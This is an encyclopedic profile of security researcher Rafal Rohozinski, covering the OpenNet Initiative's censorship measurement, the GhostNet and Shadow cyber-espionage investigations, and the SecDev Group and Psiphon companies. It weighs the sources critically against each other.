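# Rafal Rohozinski: career and public arguments on internet control, cyber conflict and AI

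## United Nations field work, Cambridge and the study of internet censorship

Rafal Rohozinski is a Canadian security researcher and company founder who has worked on internet censorship, cyber espionage and, later, the politics of artificial intelligence. In the 2000s he co-founded one research project that measured how states block the internet and another that investigated cyber spying. He also founded the SecDev Group, a consultancy that analyses security and digital risk. His career is relevant to current debates about cyber conflict and AI mainly because he has a track record. He was writing about the Russian internet in 1999, and in 2010 he made some fairly specific predictions, which can now be checked, about how governments would control what people see online.

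His main posts, in rough order:

- Up to late 2006: field work for the United Nations and other agencies, including a post as adviser to the Palestinian Authority
- 2000s: director of the Advanced Network Research Group (ANRG) at the University of Cambridge
- 2002 to 2014: co-founder and a principal investigator of the OpenNet Initiative (ONI), a multi-university project on state filtering and surveillance of the internet
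- 2008 to 2012: senior adviser to the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto laboratory under the political scientist Ronald Deibert
- 2009: co-author of the report that exposed GhostNet, an espionage network with infected computers in 103 countries
- Later: head of the SecDev Group, and senior fellow at two think tanks, the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London and the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Waterloo, Canada

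Much of this outline is based on biographical notes that aren't always consistent. One of them, the World Economic Forum's profile *Rafal Rohozinski*, is written in the first person.

### Field work and a paper on the Russian internet

The fullest account of the UN years is a biography from Harvard, the Berkman Center's *Rafal Rohozinski's Homepage*, which dates from some time after late 2006. It lists over 17 years of field work for the UN and other agencies, which would put the start at around 1990, on subjects from security and negotiations to communications and IT. The work took him to 37 countries in the former Soviet Union, the Middle East and Africa, but the biography doesn't break these down by agency or length of stay, so the number could include short missions as well as long postings. The most specific job it lists is Chief Technical Advisor to the Palestinian Authority, which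 he finished in late 2006. It also lists papers for the US Department of Defense and a US Army War College study of "information effects" in counterinsurgency, so he was already working for defence clients as well as development ones.

The discrepancies between sources are small. The Berkman Center biography lists him as a Ford Foundation and Social Science Research Council scholar from 2002 to 2005, while Powerbase's *Rafal Rohozinski*, a wiki entry that draws on a Cambridge web page, gives 2004 as the end date. Both list him as a visiting fellow of Canada's International Development Research Centre. The World Economic Forum profile describes him as a former "Senior Fellow" there and names a Canadian research council with nearly the same initials instead of the American one. Such discrepancies are still a reason to prefer documents from the time where they exist.

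One such document is *Mapping Russian cyberspace* (Rohozinski, 1999), a 29-page discussion paper that the UN Research Institute for Social Development published in Geneva in October 1999. Rohozinski considered what the internet might mean for democracy in Russia, starting with the infrastructure. The Russian network was then the 23rd largest in the world and was growing more slowly than the global average. An underdeveloped telephone system held it back. Competing operators ran the telephone system, and some of their systems could not work together.

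That was a sober starting point, but Bodrunova and Litvinenko, in *New media political protest*, later counted him among the Western experts who expected the technology to help democratise Russia, before scholarly opinion turned sceptical in Vladimir Putin's second term. They mention him only in passing, alongside another expert, so this is weak evidence of what he concluded. By 2010 he was firmly among the sceptics.

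### The Cambridge group and the OpenNet Initiative

The ANRG was a group within the Cambridge Security Programme. According to Powerbase, its director's projects were to map the "tele-geographies" of conflict in Palestine, the Caucasus, Colombia and Somalia, record state censorship and surveillance around the world, and follow the development of information warfare. Telegeography here means charting who communicates with whom, and over what infrastructure, in places where governments have little control.

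The dates usually given for his directorship, 2000 to 2008, come from an online encyclopedia. Documents closer to the time are less precise. An OpenNet Initiative press release from May 2006 names the ANRG as a partner. The Berkman Center biography lists him as director some time after late 2006, and the Cambridge website still listed him in April 2009, though that page may have been out of date. His own profile gives only "the 2000's".

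In 2006 the ONI had four partners: the ANRG, the Citizen Lab, Harvard's Berkman Center and the Oxford Internet Institute. The OpenNet Initiative's *About ONI* later listed three, with the SecDev Group in place of the ANRG. Rohozinski was one of four principal investigators, along with Deibert and the Harvard scholars John Palfrey and Jonathan Zittrain, and he directed the researchers in the former Soviet states and the Middle East.

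The project's central question was whether a web page that loads in an open country also loads in the country being tested. The OpenNet Initiative's *ONI Methodology, Tools, and Data FAQ* describes the procedure, and *Characterizing Web Censorship Worldwide* (Gill, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues, 2014) gives more detail.

1. Researchers drew up two lists of web addresses. A global list of about 1,500 mostly English-language sites served for every country. Regional experts added a local list, with anything from under ten addresses to several hundred. The lists covered politics, social topics such as sexuality and gambling, armed conflict, and internet tools such as translation and circumvention services.
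2. A volunteer or researcher inside the country, after a meeting that explained the risks, ran the ONI's software on a connection like an ordinary user's, with no tool for getting around blocks. The ONI stayed out of places it thought too dangerous, such as Cuba, North Korea and wartime Syria.
3. The software requested each page from inside the country and, at the same time, from the University of Toronto, where the network did not censor that kind of content.
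4. Analysts compared the two results. A notice saying that the page was forbidden settled the matter. An error message did not, since ordinary faults produce errors too, so where they could they repeated the test over several days and with different internet providers.
5. Country specialists added the legal and political background, and the ONI published a country profile with a rating that ran from "no evidence" of filtering to "pervasive".

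The method holds up fairly well. Gill and colleagues went back over five years of the data, from 77 countries and 286 internet providers. In authoritarian countries, locally relevant addresses turned up as much as three to five times more blocking. Academic networks blocked 26% less content on average than the connections of ordinary users, so a cheaper study run from university computers would have missed a good deal. The reanalysis also found blocking that the ONI's first pass had overlooked. And because the ONI tended to test around elections and protests instead of at regular intervals, trends over time are hard to read from its data. (Four of the six researchers worked at the Citizen Lab, so this was not quite an outside audit.)

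A large share of the test sessions in that dataset took place in Rohozinski's region. Kyrgyzstan had the most, with 738, compared with 415 in China. Belarus, Azerbaijan, Ukraine and Russia each had over 100.

The four principal investigators edited the results into a series of books from MIT Press, beginning with *Access Denied* in 2008 and *Access Controlled* in 2010. The partners closed the OpenNet Initiative in December 2014 with a farewell note, *Looking Forward*, and kept the project's archive online.

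### Three generations of information controls

The ONI's tests in the former Soviet Union found wide-scale filtering only in Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan, although most governments in the region were authoritarian or close to it. In *Control and Subversion in Russian Cyberspace*, a chapter of *Access Controlled*, Deibert and Rohozinski argued that the other governments also controlled the internet, but by means the tests were not designed to detect. They sorted these means into three "generations".

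First-generation controls deny access to particular sites by blocking servers, domain names, keywords or IP addresses. In Uzbekistan, the security service compiled lists of forbidden sites, sent them to every internet provider and made spot checks for compliance.

Second-generation controls give the state legal grounds and technical means to cut off information when it matters most, and to hide or excuse doing so. Legal measures include compulsory website registration and broad slander laws. Covert measures include quiet requests to providers, brief outages, and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with traffic until it fails. The chapter's Russian example is Kompromat.ru, which published documents on official corruption. Several large providers de-registered or filtered the site, and it stayed unreachable throughout the 2008 presidential election. Service later returned, and the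 block was explained as an accident.

Third-generation controls leave information online and compete with it through propaganda, disinformation, surveillance and intimidation. Before the Russian elections, according to the chapter, pro-government forces spread false information that led opposition supporters into an ambush, where attackers beat several of them severely. The OpenNet Initiative's country profile, *Russia* (2010), describes a milder case. When the opposition marched in Moscow in April 2007, a pro-Putin blogger and his team wrote so much about a smaller pro-Kremlin march that they pushed posts about the opposition march out of the top five blog posts on Yandex, the leading Russian portal.

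To explain why these methods would develop there first, Deibert and Rohozinski pointed to the "color revolutions" in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan, which had taught governments that the danger lay in mobilisation more than in any particular page. They also stressed how central the Russian-language internet had become to politics. As part of their evidence, they said the region's internet use had grown by 7,208% between 2000 and 2008, more than five times the growth in the next fastest region, the Middle East. But that figure is a plain average over twelve countries, pushed up by Uzbekistan and Tajikistan, which started from almost nothing. Weighted by users, the same table gives about 1,400%, roughly level with the Middle East.

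The classification itself is a bigger problem. Deibert and Rohozinski reported that none of the six more democratic countries in the region used first-generation controls. But two of the six, Armenia and Georgia, had blocked online content. Armenia filtered YouTube during its 2008 state of emergency, and Georgia ordered providers to block Russian media during that year's war. The chapter classifies both cases as second-generation controls because the blocks were temporary and tied to a crisis. The finding that freer states avoid filtering is therefore partly a result of how Deibert and Rohozinski defined the categories.

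The evidence for covert interference is also more mixed than the chapter suggests. Deibert and Rohozinski wrote that ONI monitoring of elections in Kyrgyzstan in 2005 and Belarus in 2006 gave the first "technically verified" results of deliberate tampering for political effect. The Berkman Center's announcement at the time, *Internet Watch Report*, was more cautious about Belarus. It noted little evidence of systematic filtering and said that opposition sites had on average stayed reachable. The report's summary, in the OpenNet Initiative's *The Internet and Elections* (2006), found some of the opposition's complaints misguided and others justified, since some sensitive sites did become unreachable at times. One contributor had examined the domain name system, which translates site names into numerical addresses. The contributor reported suspicious behaviour but no proof of outright filtering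 in *The Internet and Elections*, a post on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, and warned against blaming malice for what incompetence could explain.

Kyrgyzstan is the better example. The ONI did document denial-of-service attacks there, carried out by hackers for hire in Ukraine. Nobody established who had paid for the attacks, though the chapter names rogue elements of the security services as the suspects. The tests could show that something had happened to a site without showing who was responsible.

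### Was filtering the wrong thing to measure?

These gaps are the best argument for continuing to measure filtering. Another researcher can check whether a page is blocked, and the same test works in Tashkent and in Toronto. A flood of pro-government blog posts may come from the state, paid helpers or sincere supporters, and by the chapter's own account it is nearly impossible to tell which. If an absence of blocking can also be a sign of cleverer control, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. The OpenNet Initiative took this problem seriously. It says it based its ratings on test results alone and covered surveillance and the intimidation of bloggers in its written profiles. Donors who tie aid to internet freedom also have to choose between remote measurement and expert analysis, and *Is remote measurement a better assessment of internet censorship than expert analysis*,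 a literature review, found little work comparing the two.

Still, filtering is not the only form of internet control, even if it needs careful measurement. Kompromat.ru's readers lost access to the site when they most wanted it, whatever the recorded cause. Freedom House's separate report, *Freedom on the Net 2012*, also supports the chapter. It reported that denial-of-service attacks and smear campaigns against Russian activists were becoming more common in 2011, along with calls from the security service to activists' parents.

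Other writers disagreed with the pessimism itself, arguing that the internet mostly weakens authoritarian rule, whatever governments try. Their best evidence is the demonstrations that followed Russia's parliamentary election of December 2011. *Democracy, protest and public sphere in Russia after the 2011-12 anti-government protests* argues that the rise of social networks largely made the protests possible, and Freedom House likewise describes numerous demonstrations organised through them. The techniques that Deibert and Rohozinski had described were in full use by then, but they did not stop people from gathering. The state was also not alone in using them. *Turning the Virtual Tables*, which proposes a rival classification of internet controls, found that anti-government bots were about as active as pro-government ones in a sample of Russian Twitter data from 2014.

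But the protests failed, and the journalist Andrei Soldatov concludes in *Paradoxes of participation* that the web never fulfilled its democratic promise in Russia. Social networks made it easier to gather crowds but not much easier to change the government. Later events support Deibert and Rohozinski's view on this question.

Later events did not support their forecast about filtering. They expected blocking to become increasingly rare outside a few kinds of content, because it was costly for business and easy to get around with tools such as Psiphon, whose company Rohozinski also headed. They suggested that China's "floodgates may open sooner rather than later". They allowed that direct blocking might increase in Russia, but thought it much more likely that the state would keep refining its subtler methods. Russia did both. According to The Moscow Times (2015), it had banned ten thousand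 web pages and sites since 2012, and a 2014 law made bloggers with more than 3,000 hits a day register with the authorities. That law resembles the registration rules that the chapter had listed as a second-generation control then under consideration in Moscow, so the prediction about subtler methods came true even though the one about blocking failed. Measurements cited in *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024) show that blocking widened again after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

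The word "generations" was probably a mistake, since it suggests that newer methods replace older ones. The chapter's point that all three can exist together has aged best. Blocking has also spread to places where the chapter did not cover it. The 2024 paper is mainly about the European Union's internet sanctions against Russian media, which use a first-generation technique on a second-generation legal basis.

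## The Information Warfare Monitor and the GhostNet investigation

The ONI's tests could detect blocked websites but could not identify who was spying on a network. Rohozinski and Deibert had a second project, the Information Warfare Monitor (IWM), which they founded and served as principal investigators. It studied conflict in cyberspace, including espionage, surveillance and targeted malware (software that secretly takes over a computer). Rohozinski's company, the SecDev Group, handled the fieldwork, and the analysis was based at Deibert's Citizen Lab.

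It isn't clear whether the Information Warfare Monitor (IWM) began in 2002 or 2003, because its own closing statement gives both years. All the findings listed in the statement date from 2008 or later. In 2008 the IWM found that Skype and its Chinese partner, TOM Online, were logging millions of records of users' chats and calls and storing them insecurely.

In 2009 the IWM listed support from the SecDev Group and donations from Psiphon Inc. and Palantir, an American data analytics company. Later backers included the MacArthur Foundation and a research centre at the University of Toronto. Rohozinski ran SecDev and also worked at Psiphon, and SecDev partnered with Palantir to build tools for tracking hackers and cyber espionage, according to Citizen Lab's profile of him, *A warrior against cyber Armageddon*. So he had a commercial interest in the subject, but there's no sign that it shaped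 the findings. The GhostNet report was more cautious than a company looking for clients might have liked.

### From Dharamsala to the control servers

The investigation ran from June 2008 to March 2009. The main account is *Tracking GhostNet* (2009), by the Information Warfare Monitor (IWM). At first, the IWM's field researcher, Greg Walton, planned only to collect malware samples from Tibetan groups in Dharamsala, the Indian town where the Tibetan government-in-exile is based, and to teach officials basic computer security. Then the Dalai Lama's representative in Geneva, Tseten Samdup, asked for a security review of the Dalai Lama's private office.

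The office had reason to worry because, after its staff emailed an invitation to a foreign diplomat, the Chinese government warned the diplomat's office against the meeting before the staff could follow up by telephone. *The snooping dragon* (Nagaraja and Anderson, 2009), a separate Cambridge report on the same case, describes the incident. Shishir Nagaraja, a computer security researcher, joined the fieldwork in Dharamsala for five days in September 2008.

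The office had 23 computers on its network. The researchers consulted the staff, picked one that seemed likely to be infected, and recorded all its traffic. The computer was in contact with servers in China and, as they watched, uploaded several documents, including a list of thousands of email addresses and a paper on the negotiating position of the Dalai Lama's envoy. Further tests found malware at the government-in-exile, at Tibetan offices in London and New York, and at Drewla, a group whose members chat online with people in China.

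The attackers mostly got in by email. One message from July 2008 seemed to come from a Tibet campaign group and carried a Word document about identity books for Tibetans in exile. Opening it installed the malware and displayed a harmless-looking document, so the reader noticed nothing. Only 11 of 34 antivirus programs detected the malware.

The work moved to Toronto in December 2008, where Nart Villeneuve traced the recorded traffic back to the servers that controlled the infected machines. The attackers had not secured the control pages, and Villeneuve got into 26 copies of them by guessing file names. The copies were on four servers, three in China and one in the United States. The pages listed every infected computer that had reported in, let the operator send commands, and showed the results. One entry was the computer from the Dalai Lama's office, which linked the control pages to the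 fieldwork.

The team then deliberately infected one of its own computers and used the attackers' control page to make it download gh0st RAT, a remote-control program freely available online. Someone using an internet connection on Hainan, an island province of China, soon began sending the computer commands. The program let an operator search and copy files, log keystrokes, capture the screen, and switch on the webcam and microphone.

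This shows what the operators could do more than what they did. The IWM team wrote that they were "almost certainly" removing documents and switching on cameras, but acknowledged in the same report that it had seen them obtain only system information and lists of file names. The most striking theft in the report, of documents from the Dalai Lama's office, was probably not GhostNet's work. The researchers had found two families of malware on the office computer, and the documents went to a server belonging to the family that was not GhostNet's. *Shadows in the Cloud* (2010), the follow-up report by the Information Warfare Monitor and Shadowserver Foundation, confirmed that the server's addresses were not part of GhostNet.

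### How solid are the numbers?

The investigation found at least 1,295 infected computers in 103 countries, close to 30% of them "high-value" targets. To get the total, the team merged the lists from all the control servers and removed duplicates, counting by computer name where there was one and by internet address where there wasn't. Removing duplicates mattered because one computer could appear under many addresses; 117 addresses in Mexico appeared to belong to a single computer. The total is a minimum because it includes only machines that had reported to the servers the team could see.

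The "high-value" share is less certain. It covers 397 computers that the team placed at embassies, ministries or international organisations, or judged significant to China's relations with Tibet, Taiwan or India. (The report prints this as 26.7% of the total, but 397 out of 1,295 is 30.7%, so the headline figure is right and the printed percentage is an error.) The team graded its confidence in each identification as high, medium or low. Low meant that the identification rested only on the computer's name, which the team warned could be anything the owner liked.

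The report's table of selected targets covers about 350 infections, roughly half of them low-confidence. A Taiwanese trade body and Vietnam's state oil company account for over 150 of the infections. A fairer summary might be that GhostNet reached a few dozen sensitive institutions for certain, including the foreign ministries of Iran, Latvia and Bangladesh and an unclassified computer at NATO, and probably a few dozen more.

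### Who did what

The report's credits are unusually clear:

- Walton ran the fieldwork in India, Europe and North America.
- Nagaraja helped to collect technical data in Dharamsala.
- Villeneuve found and explored the control servers and led the data analysis.
- Five people drafted the report: Deibert, Arnav Manchanda of the SecDev Group, Rohozinski, Villeneuve and Walton.

Rohozinski was therefore a joint leader and co-author. He and Deibert signed the foreword, and the University of Toronto's press release, *Investigation detects cyber espionage network* (2009), quotes them together. Rohozinski's companies also supplied much of the staff, including Walton, a SecDev associate, and Villeneuve, Psiphon's chief technology officer. The credits do not list Rohozinski as collecting the data or finding the servers.

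### Was it the Chinese state?

The IWM team called Chinese state espionage the "most obvious explanation" but declined to adopt it. The evidence for it was circumstantial. Many of the targets mattered to Chinese foreign and defence policy, and they formed an arc around China's southern border from India to Taiwan. The attackers connected from Hainan, which has a Chinese signals intelligence facility, and a Hainan government web server hosted some of their malicious files.

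Against this, the team pointed out that gh0st RAT can work through a relay, so the Hainan connections might have come from hijacked machines. China also had some 300 million internet users, which made a Chinese address weak evidence of anything. They listed several other explanations:

- Infected emails had spread between contacts, and the high-value targets were there by coincidence.
- Criminals were stealing information to sell, possibly to a state.
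- "Patriotic hackers" were acting on their own or with tacit official approval.
- Another state was working through Chinese computers to mislead investigators.

Coincidence seems the least likely explanation, at least for the Tibetan targets, since someone had written emails especially for them. Coincidence may still explain why a few organisations had dozens of infections each. Criminals or patriotic hackers who passed material to the state are harder to rule out.

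Nagaraja and Anderson had no such hesitation. They wrote that "agents of the Chinese government" had broken into the Dalai Lama's office. Neither was an outsider to Rohozinski's circle. Until May 2008 the ONI had paid for Nagaraja's studentship, and Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, had been one of its principal investigators. They gave three main reasons:

1. Chinese officials had acted on information from a private email, in the incident with the diplomat.
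2. The office's email server had recorded successful logins from Chinese and Hong Kong internet providers that no one in the office used. Many were in Xinjiang, where, according to Nagaraja and Anderson, police and intelligence units that deal with Tibetan campaigners have their base.
3. The malware sent files to three servers in Sichuan, the province of the intelligence unit that monitors the Dalai Lama's office.

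The diplomat incident is the best of these because it concerns what someone did with the information, not just where a computer was. It isn't conclusive, though. Nagaraja and Anderson themselves found that the office's email travelled unencrypted and that some of its passwords took about 15 minutes to crack. The leak could also have been at the diplomat's end. Nagaraja and Anderson thought a capable individual could have carried out the whole attack, and they could not explain why some logins came through a proxy service linked to Falun Gong, a religious movement that Beijing also opposes.

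The two reports also addressed somewhat different questions. Nagaraja and Anderson asked who had broken into one office, whose main adversary was well known, while the IWM had to account for computers in 103 countries. The Dalai Lama's office also had two families of malware, so the Cambridge evidence may partly concern the other one.

Outside opinion was similarly divided. In *Ghostly goings on*, a note in the trade journal Virus Bulletin, Martin (2009) pointed out that the IWM researchers had been careful about attribution. James A. Lewis, a former diplomat and computer security expert quoted in Infosec Institute's *GhostNet*, thought the choice of Tibetan targets strongly indicated official involvement.

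China denied any role in GhostNet. On 31 March 2009, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Qin Gang said that China opposed hacking and blamed the story on people possessed by a "ghost called 'cold war'", according to China Daily's *China debunks 'cyber spy' rumor* (2009). VOA's *China Denies Any Role in 'GhostNet' Computer Hacking* reported much the same remarks. Qin did not address the servers or the Hainan connections in either account.

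Later evidence has done little to settle who was behind GhostNet. In 2010 the IWM still called its attribution "a mystery", and the Berkman Klein Center's *GhostNet*, a short case summary, also records no conclusive link to the Chinese government. In a 2015 press article that Strategic Study India (2015) reposted, the analyst Mark Stokes attributed the hacking of networks connected to the Dalai Lama to a Chinese army reconnaissance bureau under the Chengdu Military Region. This supports what Nagaraja and Anderson concluded about the Dalai Lama's office. But Chengdu is in Sichuan, not Hainan, and the article doesn't mention GhostNet.

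The Chinese state was probably reading the Dalai Lama's mail. Whether it also ran GhostNet is less certain, and the IWM was right to treat the two claims separately.

### "The first"

Rohozinski's later biographies are less careful than his report:

| Biography | How it describes GhostNet |
|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | "the first state-sponsored cyber-espionage network" to be documented |
| CYBERSEC Forum, 2021 | "the first documented Chinese cyber espionage network", found by a team he led |
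| CYBERSEC Forum, 2018 | "the first evidence-based investigation of a dedicated cyber-espionage network" |
| RSA Conference | a "study of Chinese cyber-espionage" that he co-wrote |

Calling GhostNet "state-sponsored" is the clearest problem, because Rohozinski and his co-authors said they could not establish state sponsorship. The 2021 biography also describes GhostNet as affecting "over 109 organizations", which matches neither the 103 countries nor the 397 high-value computers.

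The word "first" is also hard to defend. The GhostNet report supposed that the network was "neither the first nor the only one of its kind" and noted that researchers had recently found larger ones. In September 2002, Tibetan groups had reported malware from servers in mainland China. A history of such attacks by Tibet Action Institute (2024) quotes a description of a virus from Yunnan province that collected information from infected computers and emailed it to an address in Beijing. Since 2003, American officials had been investigating Titan Rain, a series of intrusions they suspected were Chinese. By 2008, the researcher Maarten Van Horenbeeck had published technical details of similar targeted attacks. Nagaraja and Anderson's paper on the Tibetan case came out on 28 March 2009, a day before the date printed on the IWM report.

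The 2018 wording is the most defensible, although Van Horenbeeck's work is a problem for it too. GhostNet was unusual because the public could see a spy network from the inside, with its control pages, its list of victims and an operator at work. The IWM's own claim that there were "few case studies" of this sort outside classified work is about right.

### *Shadows in the Cloud* and the end of the project

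The IWM published its follow-up in April 2010, after working for eight months with the Shadowserver Foundation, a group of volunteer security professionals. Walton again ran the fieldwork in Dharamsala, and Rohozinski again co-signed the foreword with Deibert. Some internet addresses the attackers had used were for sale by then, so the researchers registered them and waited for infected computers to connect. The wider investigation led them to a different network, which they named Shadow.

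This time they recovered the stolen files themselves, from 44 computers. The files included about 1,500 letters that the Dalai Lama's office had sent between January and November 2009. They also included Indian government documents, two marked "SECRET", six "RESTRICTED" and five "CONFIDENTIAL", though the team could not tell whether these came from government computers or officials' own. The attackers took 187 documents from an Indian defence institute and 99 from Indian diplomatic missions. Some were visa applications, so the theft also exposed people who had merely dealt with an Indian embassy. The researchers called this "collateral compromise", which is probably the report's most useful idea.

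The attackers had also become harder to shut out. They put instructions for infected computers on ordinary services, including three Twitter accounts, twelve Google Groups and five Yahoo mail accounts. A network administrator would see only normal web traffic, and if a control server went down, the attackers could post the address of a new one.

The team came closer to identifying the operators than it had with GhostNet. The operators had sent their Yahoo emails from Chengdu, and a blogger had traced one of the email addresses behind the network to a man there with ties to well-known Chinese hackers. Chengdu also has an army signals intelligence bureau, but the team called that connection "loose at best". The team concluded that one or more people with strong links to the Chinese criminal underground ran the network, and that the Chinese state might end up with some of what they stole. It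 had no evidence that the state directed them.

The team also changed how it warned victims. In 2009 it published its report with parts blacked out. In *Tracking GhostNet*, his note announcing the release, Deibert promised the full version within a week, by which time the authorities were supposed to have told those affected. But governments came to the researchers for information, and the researchers weren't sure whom they could safely give it to. For the Shadow case, they contacted the Canadian authorities in December 2009 and an Indian government agency in February 2010, before publishing.

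In the foreword, Deibert and Rohozinski called for a global convention on cyberspace that would oblige states not to tolerate such networks on their territory. The IWM published one more major investigation that year, into Koobface, a criminal network that had made over $2 million in a year. The IWM closed in January 2012.

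## The SecDev Group, Psiphon and the SecDev Foundation

Rohozinski's two companies, the SecDev Group and Psiphon, took part in the research on cyber espionage. They brought people and money that a university group might have struggled to find. Their involvement also meant that the same few people measured censorship, sold a way to bypass it and advised governments on security.

### From a university group to a company

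SecDev's own history, a page on its website from about 2023, says Rohozinski, Deirdre Collings and Robert Muggah founded the company in 2007. All three were Canadians who had worked in conflict zones on security and development, the two words combined in the company's name. Wikipedia's *The SecDev Group* gives the founding year as 2006 and doesn't list Muggah as a founder. This Magazine calls SecDev the first major partner of the Citizen Lab, which Deibert launched in 2001. If so, the partner was presumably Rohozinski himself or his Cambridge group, since the company didn't exist yet. The same article credits Rohozinski with originally connecting every country in the former Soviet Union to the internet, which is hard to take literally.

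The company's history isn't fully reliable either. It gives 2013 as the end date for both the ONI and the IWM, and is wrong about both. Still, 2007 fits the other evidence. In May of that year the ANRG was still a partner in the ONI. Forno (2007), in *OpenNet Initiative looks at net censorship/surveillance*, forwarded to a mailing list the ONI's description of itself, which named "four leading academic institutions". SecDev replaced the ANRG some time after that.

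This was probably much the same team under a new name, since SecDev traces its origins to the Cambridge programme. But one of the ONI's partners was now a private company with other clients.

### What SecDev sells

SecDev's main product is analysis based on open-source intelligence, meaning information from social media, public data and other sources that don't require secret access. By its own account, its work has included:

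- software tools for US Special Operations Command and the US Marine Corps
- intelligence on Libya and the Trans-Sahel for the American and British defence ministries
- help for Canada's foreign and public safety ministries with digital diplomacy and preventing extremism
- monitoring of violent extremism with the UN Development Programme, in countries including Bangladesh and Sri Lanka
- advice to Facebook and TikTok on extremist groups
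- an information security programme for the city of Ottawa

The company gives few dates and no contract values for this work, and it doesn't show how it measured the "significant impacts" it reports from the UN projects.

One project has a public record in Global Affairs Canada's *Grants and Contributions*, which lists a $638,467.59 agreement with the SecDev Group, running from January 2024 to March 2026, to monitor online extremism and cybercrime in Bangladesh around the 2024 elections. SecDev was to produce alerts and reports with its own system, the Digital Harms Monitor, and train civil society groups and selected police bodies to use them. The record lists expected results, such as better analysis and a stronger response, but doesn't show whether the project achieved them. The GhostNet and Shadow investigations are still the best examples of SecDev projects with detailed published findings.

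### Four organisations

It's easy to confuse the organisations around Rohozinski, partly because three of them have used the SecDev name.

| Organisation | Start | Main work | Rohozinski's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecDev Group | 2007 | Risk analysis and intelligence for paying clients | Co-founder and chief executive |
| Zeropoint Security | 2009, as SecDev Cyber | Commercial cybersecurity | Founder and chief executive |
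| SecDev Foundation | 2011 | Non-profit work on digital safety | Co-founder and board member |
| Psiphon Inc. | 2007 or early 2008 | Software for reaching blocked websites | Chief executive, 2009 to 2012 |

SecDev set up SecDev Cyber to sell the techniques it had developed for finding espionage networks, and renamed it Zeropoint in 2017. One product detected malware through the domain name system. Another, Blackwatch, is a commercial service close to what the ONI did. It monitors internet censorship for the BBC and other broadcasters with audiences in countries such as Syria, China and Iran.

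The SecDev Foundation works with civil society groups, women and young people in the Middle East and North Africa, Eurasia and South East Asia, according to DevelopmentAid's *The SecDev Foundation*. It helps them with digital safety, including in emergencies. The Foundation is a separate organisation, but Collings is its executive director and the World Economic Forum profile lists Rohozinski as a board member. Its size is uncertain, as SecDev counts over 60 full-time and part-time staff, while DevelopmentAid gives a range of 11 to 50.

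### How the first Psiphon worked

The Citizen Lab released Psiphon in December 2006. People in censored countries were already using public proxies, which are computers that fetch a blocked page and pass it on. As Zuckerman (2007), in *Ron Deibert on the history and future of Psiphon*, explains, these had three weaknesses. Censors could find their addresses and block them, users couldn't know who ran them, and the connection was often unencrypted. Psiphon made the proxy private:

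1. Someone in an uncensored country installed the software on a home or office computer.
2. That person gave the computer's internet address, a username and a password to someone they trusted in a censored country.
3. The second person logged in through an ordinary web browser, over an encrypted connection, with nothing to install.
4. The first person's computer fetched the blocked pages and sent them back.

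A censor would have had to find each address separately, and the user's machine held no incriminating software. But the friend who owned the proxy could see every site the user visited. Owners also took on risk themselves. At Deibert's talk in January 2007, Jonathan Zittrain asked what would happen if someone misused a volunteer's connection, and Deibert agreed that a proper legal analysis would be a good idea. Another questioner pointed out that the newest version made each proxy report to a central server, which created a list that would be valuable to a censor.

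By then people had downloaded about 80,000 copies of the proxy software, and the lead developer, Michael Hull, estimated that 20,000 to 30,000 were in use. Vietnamese and Iranian users adopted it quickly, but use was modest in China, where the designers had expected the most interest.

Rohozinski had a part in Psiphon, but the Ottawa Citizen profile that Citizen Lab reposted gives him too much credit by calling it "a service created by Rohozinski". In his talk, Deibert traced the project to the expertise of Nart Villeneuve and Michelle Levesque, and Hull led the programming. In *Recent Posts*, Deibert thanked Rohozinski, then still at Cambridge, among those who had worked on the release.

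### Why the design changed

The biggest problem was that most people in censored countries didn't have a trusted friend abroad with a spare computer. Zuckerman raised this at the talk, and Deibert replied that Psiphon "wasn't designed to be the perfect solution". Some members of diaspora communities had begun setting up accounts for strangers, but other people were writing to the Citizen Lab to ask how they could get access. Users were also cut off when home internet addresses changed. And a broadcaster that wanted to reach a million listeners could not realistically connect each of them with a volunteer.

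So Psiphon began to run the proxies itself. The first Psiphon had tried to keep its addresses secret, but the new one was designed to replace them quickly once censors found them. Nextgov's *Agency uses circumvention tools to advance democracy* (2011) describes how an early version worked for the Broadcasting Board of Governors, the US agency responsible for Voice of America. Psiphon provided a series of web addresses, each of which lasted a day or two before the authorities blocked it. The agency advertised the current address on air and by mass email, and switched to the next one when traffic suddenly dropped. Some distant Chinese provinces were slower to block addresses, so the agency could use each one for longer there than in Beijing.

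Psiphon is now an app that connects to a centrally managed network of thousands of servers. It can use a virtual private network (VPN), which sends a device's traffic through an encrypted tunnel; SSH, an encrypted protocol that engineers commonly use to control remote computers; or a web proxy. If a government blocks one route, the app can try another. TechRadar's *Iranians are resilient; they always find ways to speak* describes how the app also disguises its traffic as random noise or ordinary web browsing, and changes the size and timing of the data packets as censors adapt.

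Users no longer need a friend abroad, but they do have to trust a company they have probably never dealt with.

Conduit, the newest part of the system, partly returns to the 2006 design. It lets volunteers turn a phone or computer into a relay for people in censored countries, usually strangers. During Iran's internet restrictions in early 2026, about 200,000 members of the Iranian diaspora signed up within two weeks, according to Psiphon's *To Russians with Love* (2026), and their relays carried nearly half of the Psiphon traffic reaching the country. The company counted more than 9.5 million users in Iran on 30 January alone, roughly one Iranian in ten. A paid version lets subscribers support up to 99 friends and relatives directly, which is very close to the original design.

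Psiphon has 20 million monthly users worldwide, according to *Toronto-Based VPN Provider Plans to Quit Canada Over Lawful-Access Bill* (Mackay, 2026). All these figures seem to come from the company, and some are hard to reconcile. In April, Psiphon (2026) put the number of Conduit stations at over 1.5 million, but in a June post appealing to Russians abroad, it described a government facing "tens of thousands". The larger number may include stations that ran only briefly.

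### From the Citizen Lab to a company

Sources disagree about when Psiphon became a company, but treating incorporation and public launch as separate events resolves most of the disagreement. One encyclopedia entry gives 2003, which is too early, since Deibert was still describing a business as an idea in its early stages at the end of January 2007. Another gives early 2007. In February 2008, *Fighting Internet Censorship Worldwide* described Psiphon Inc. as "recently launched" in conjunction with the University of Toronto. The public launch came in spring 2009. In *Psiphon Launch*, Deibert called Psiphon the first company to spin out of the Citizen Lab and announced a joint research unit, Psi-Lab.

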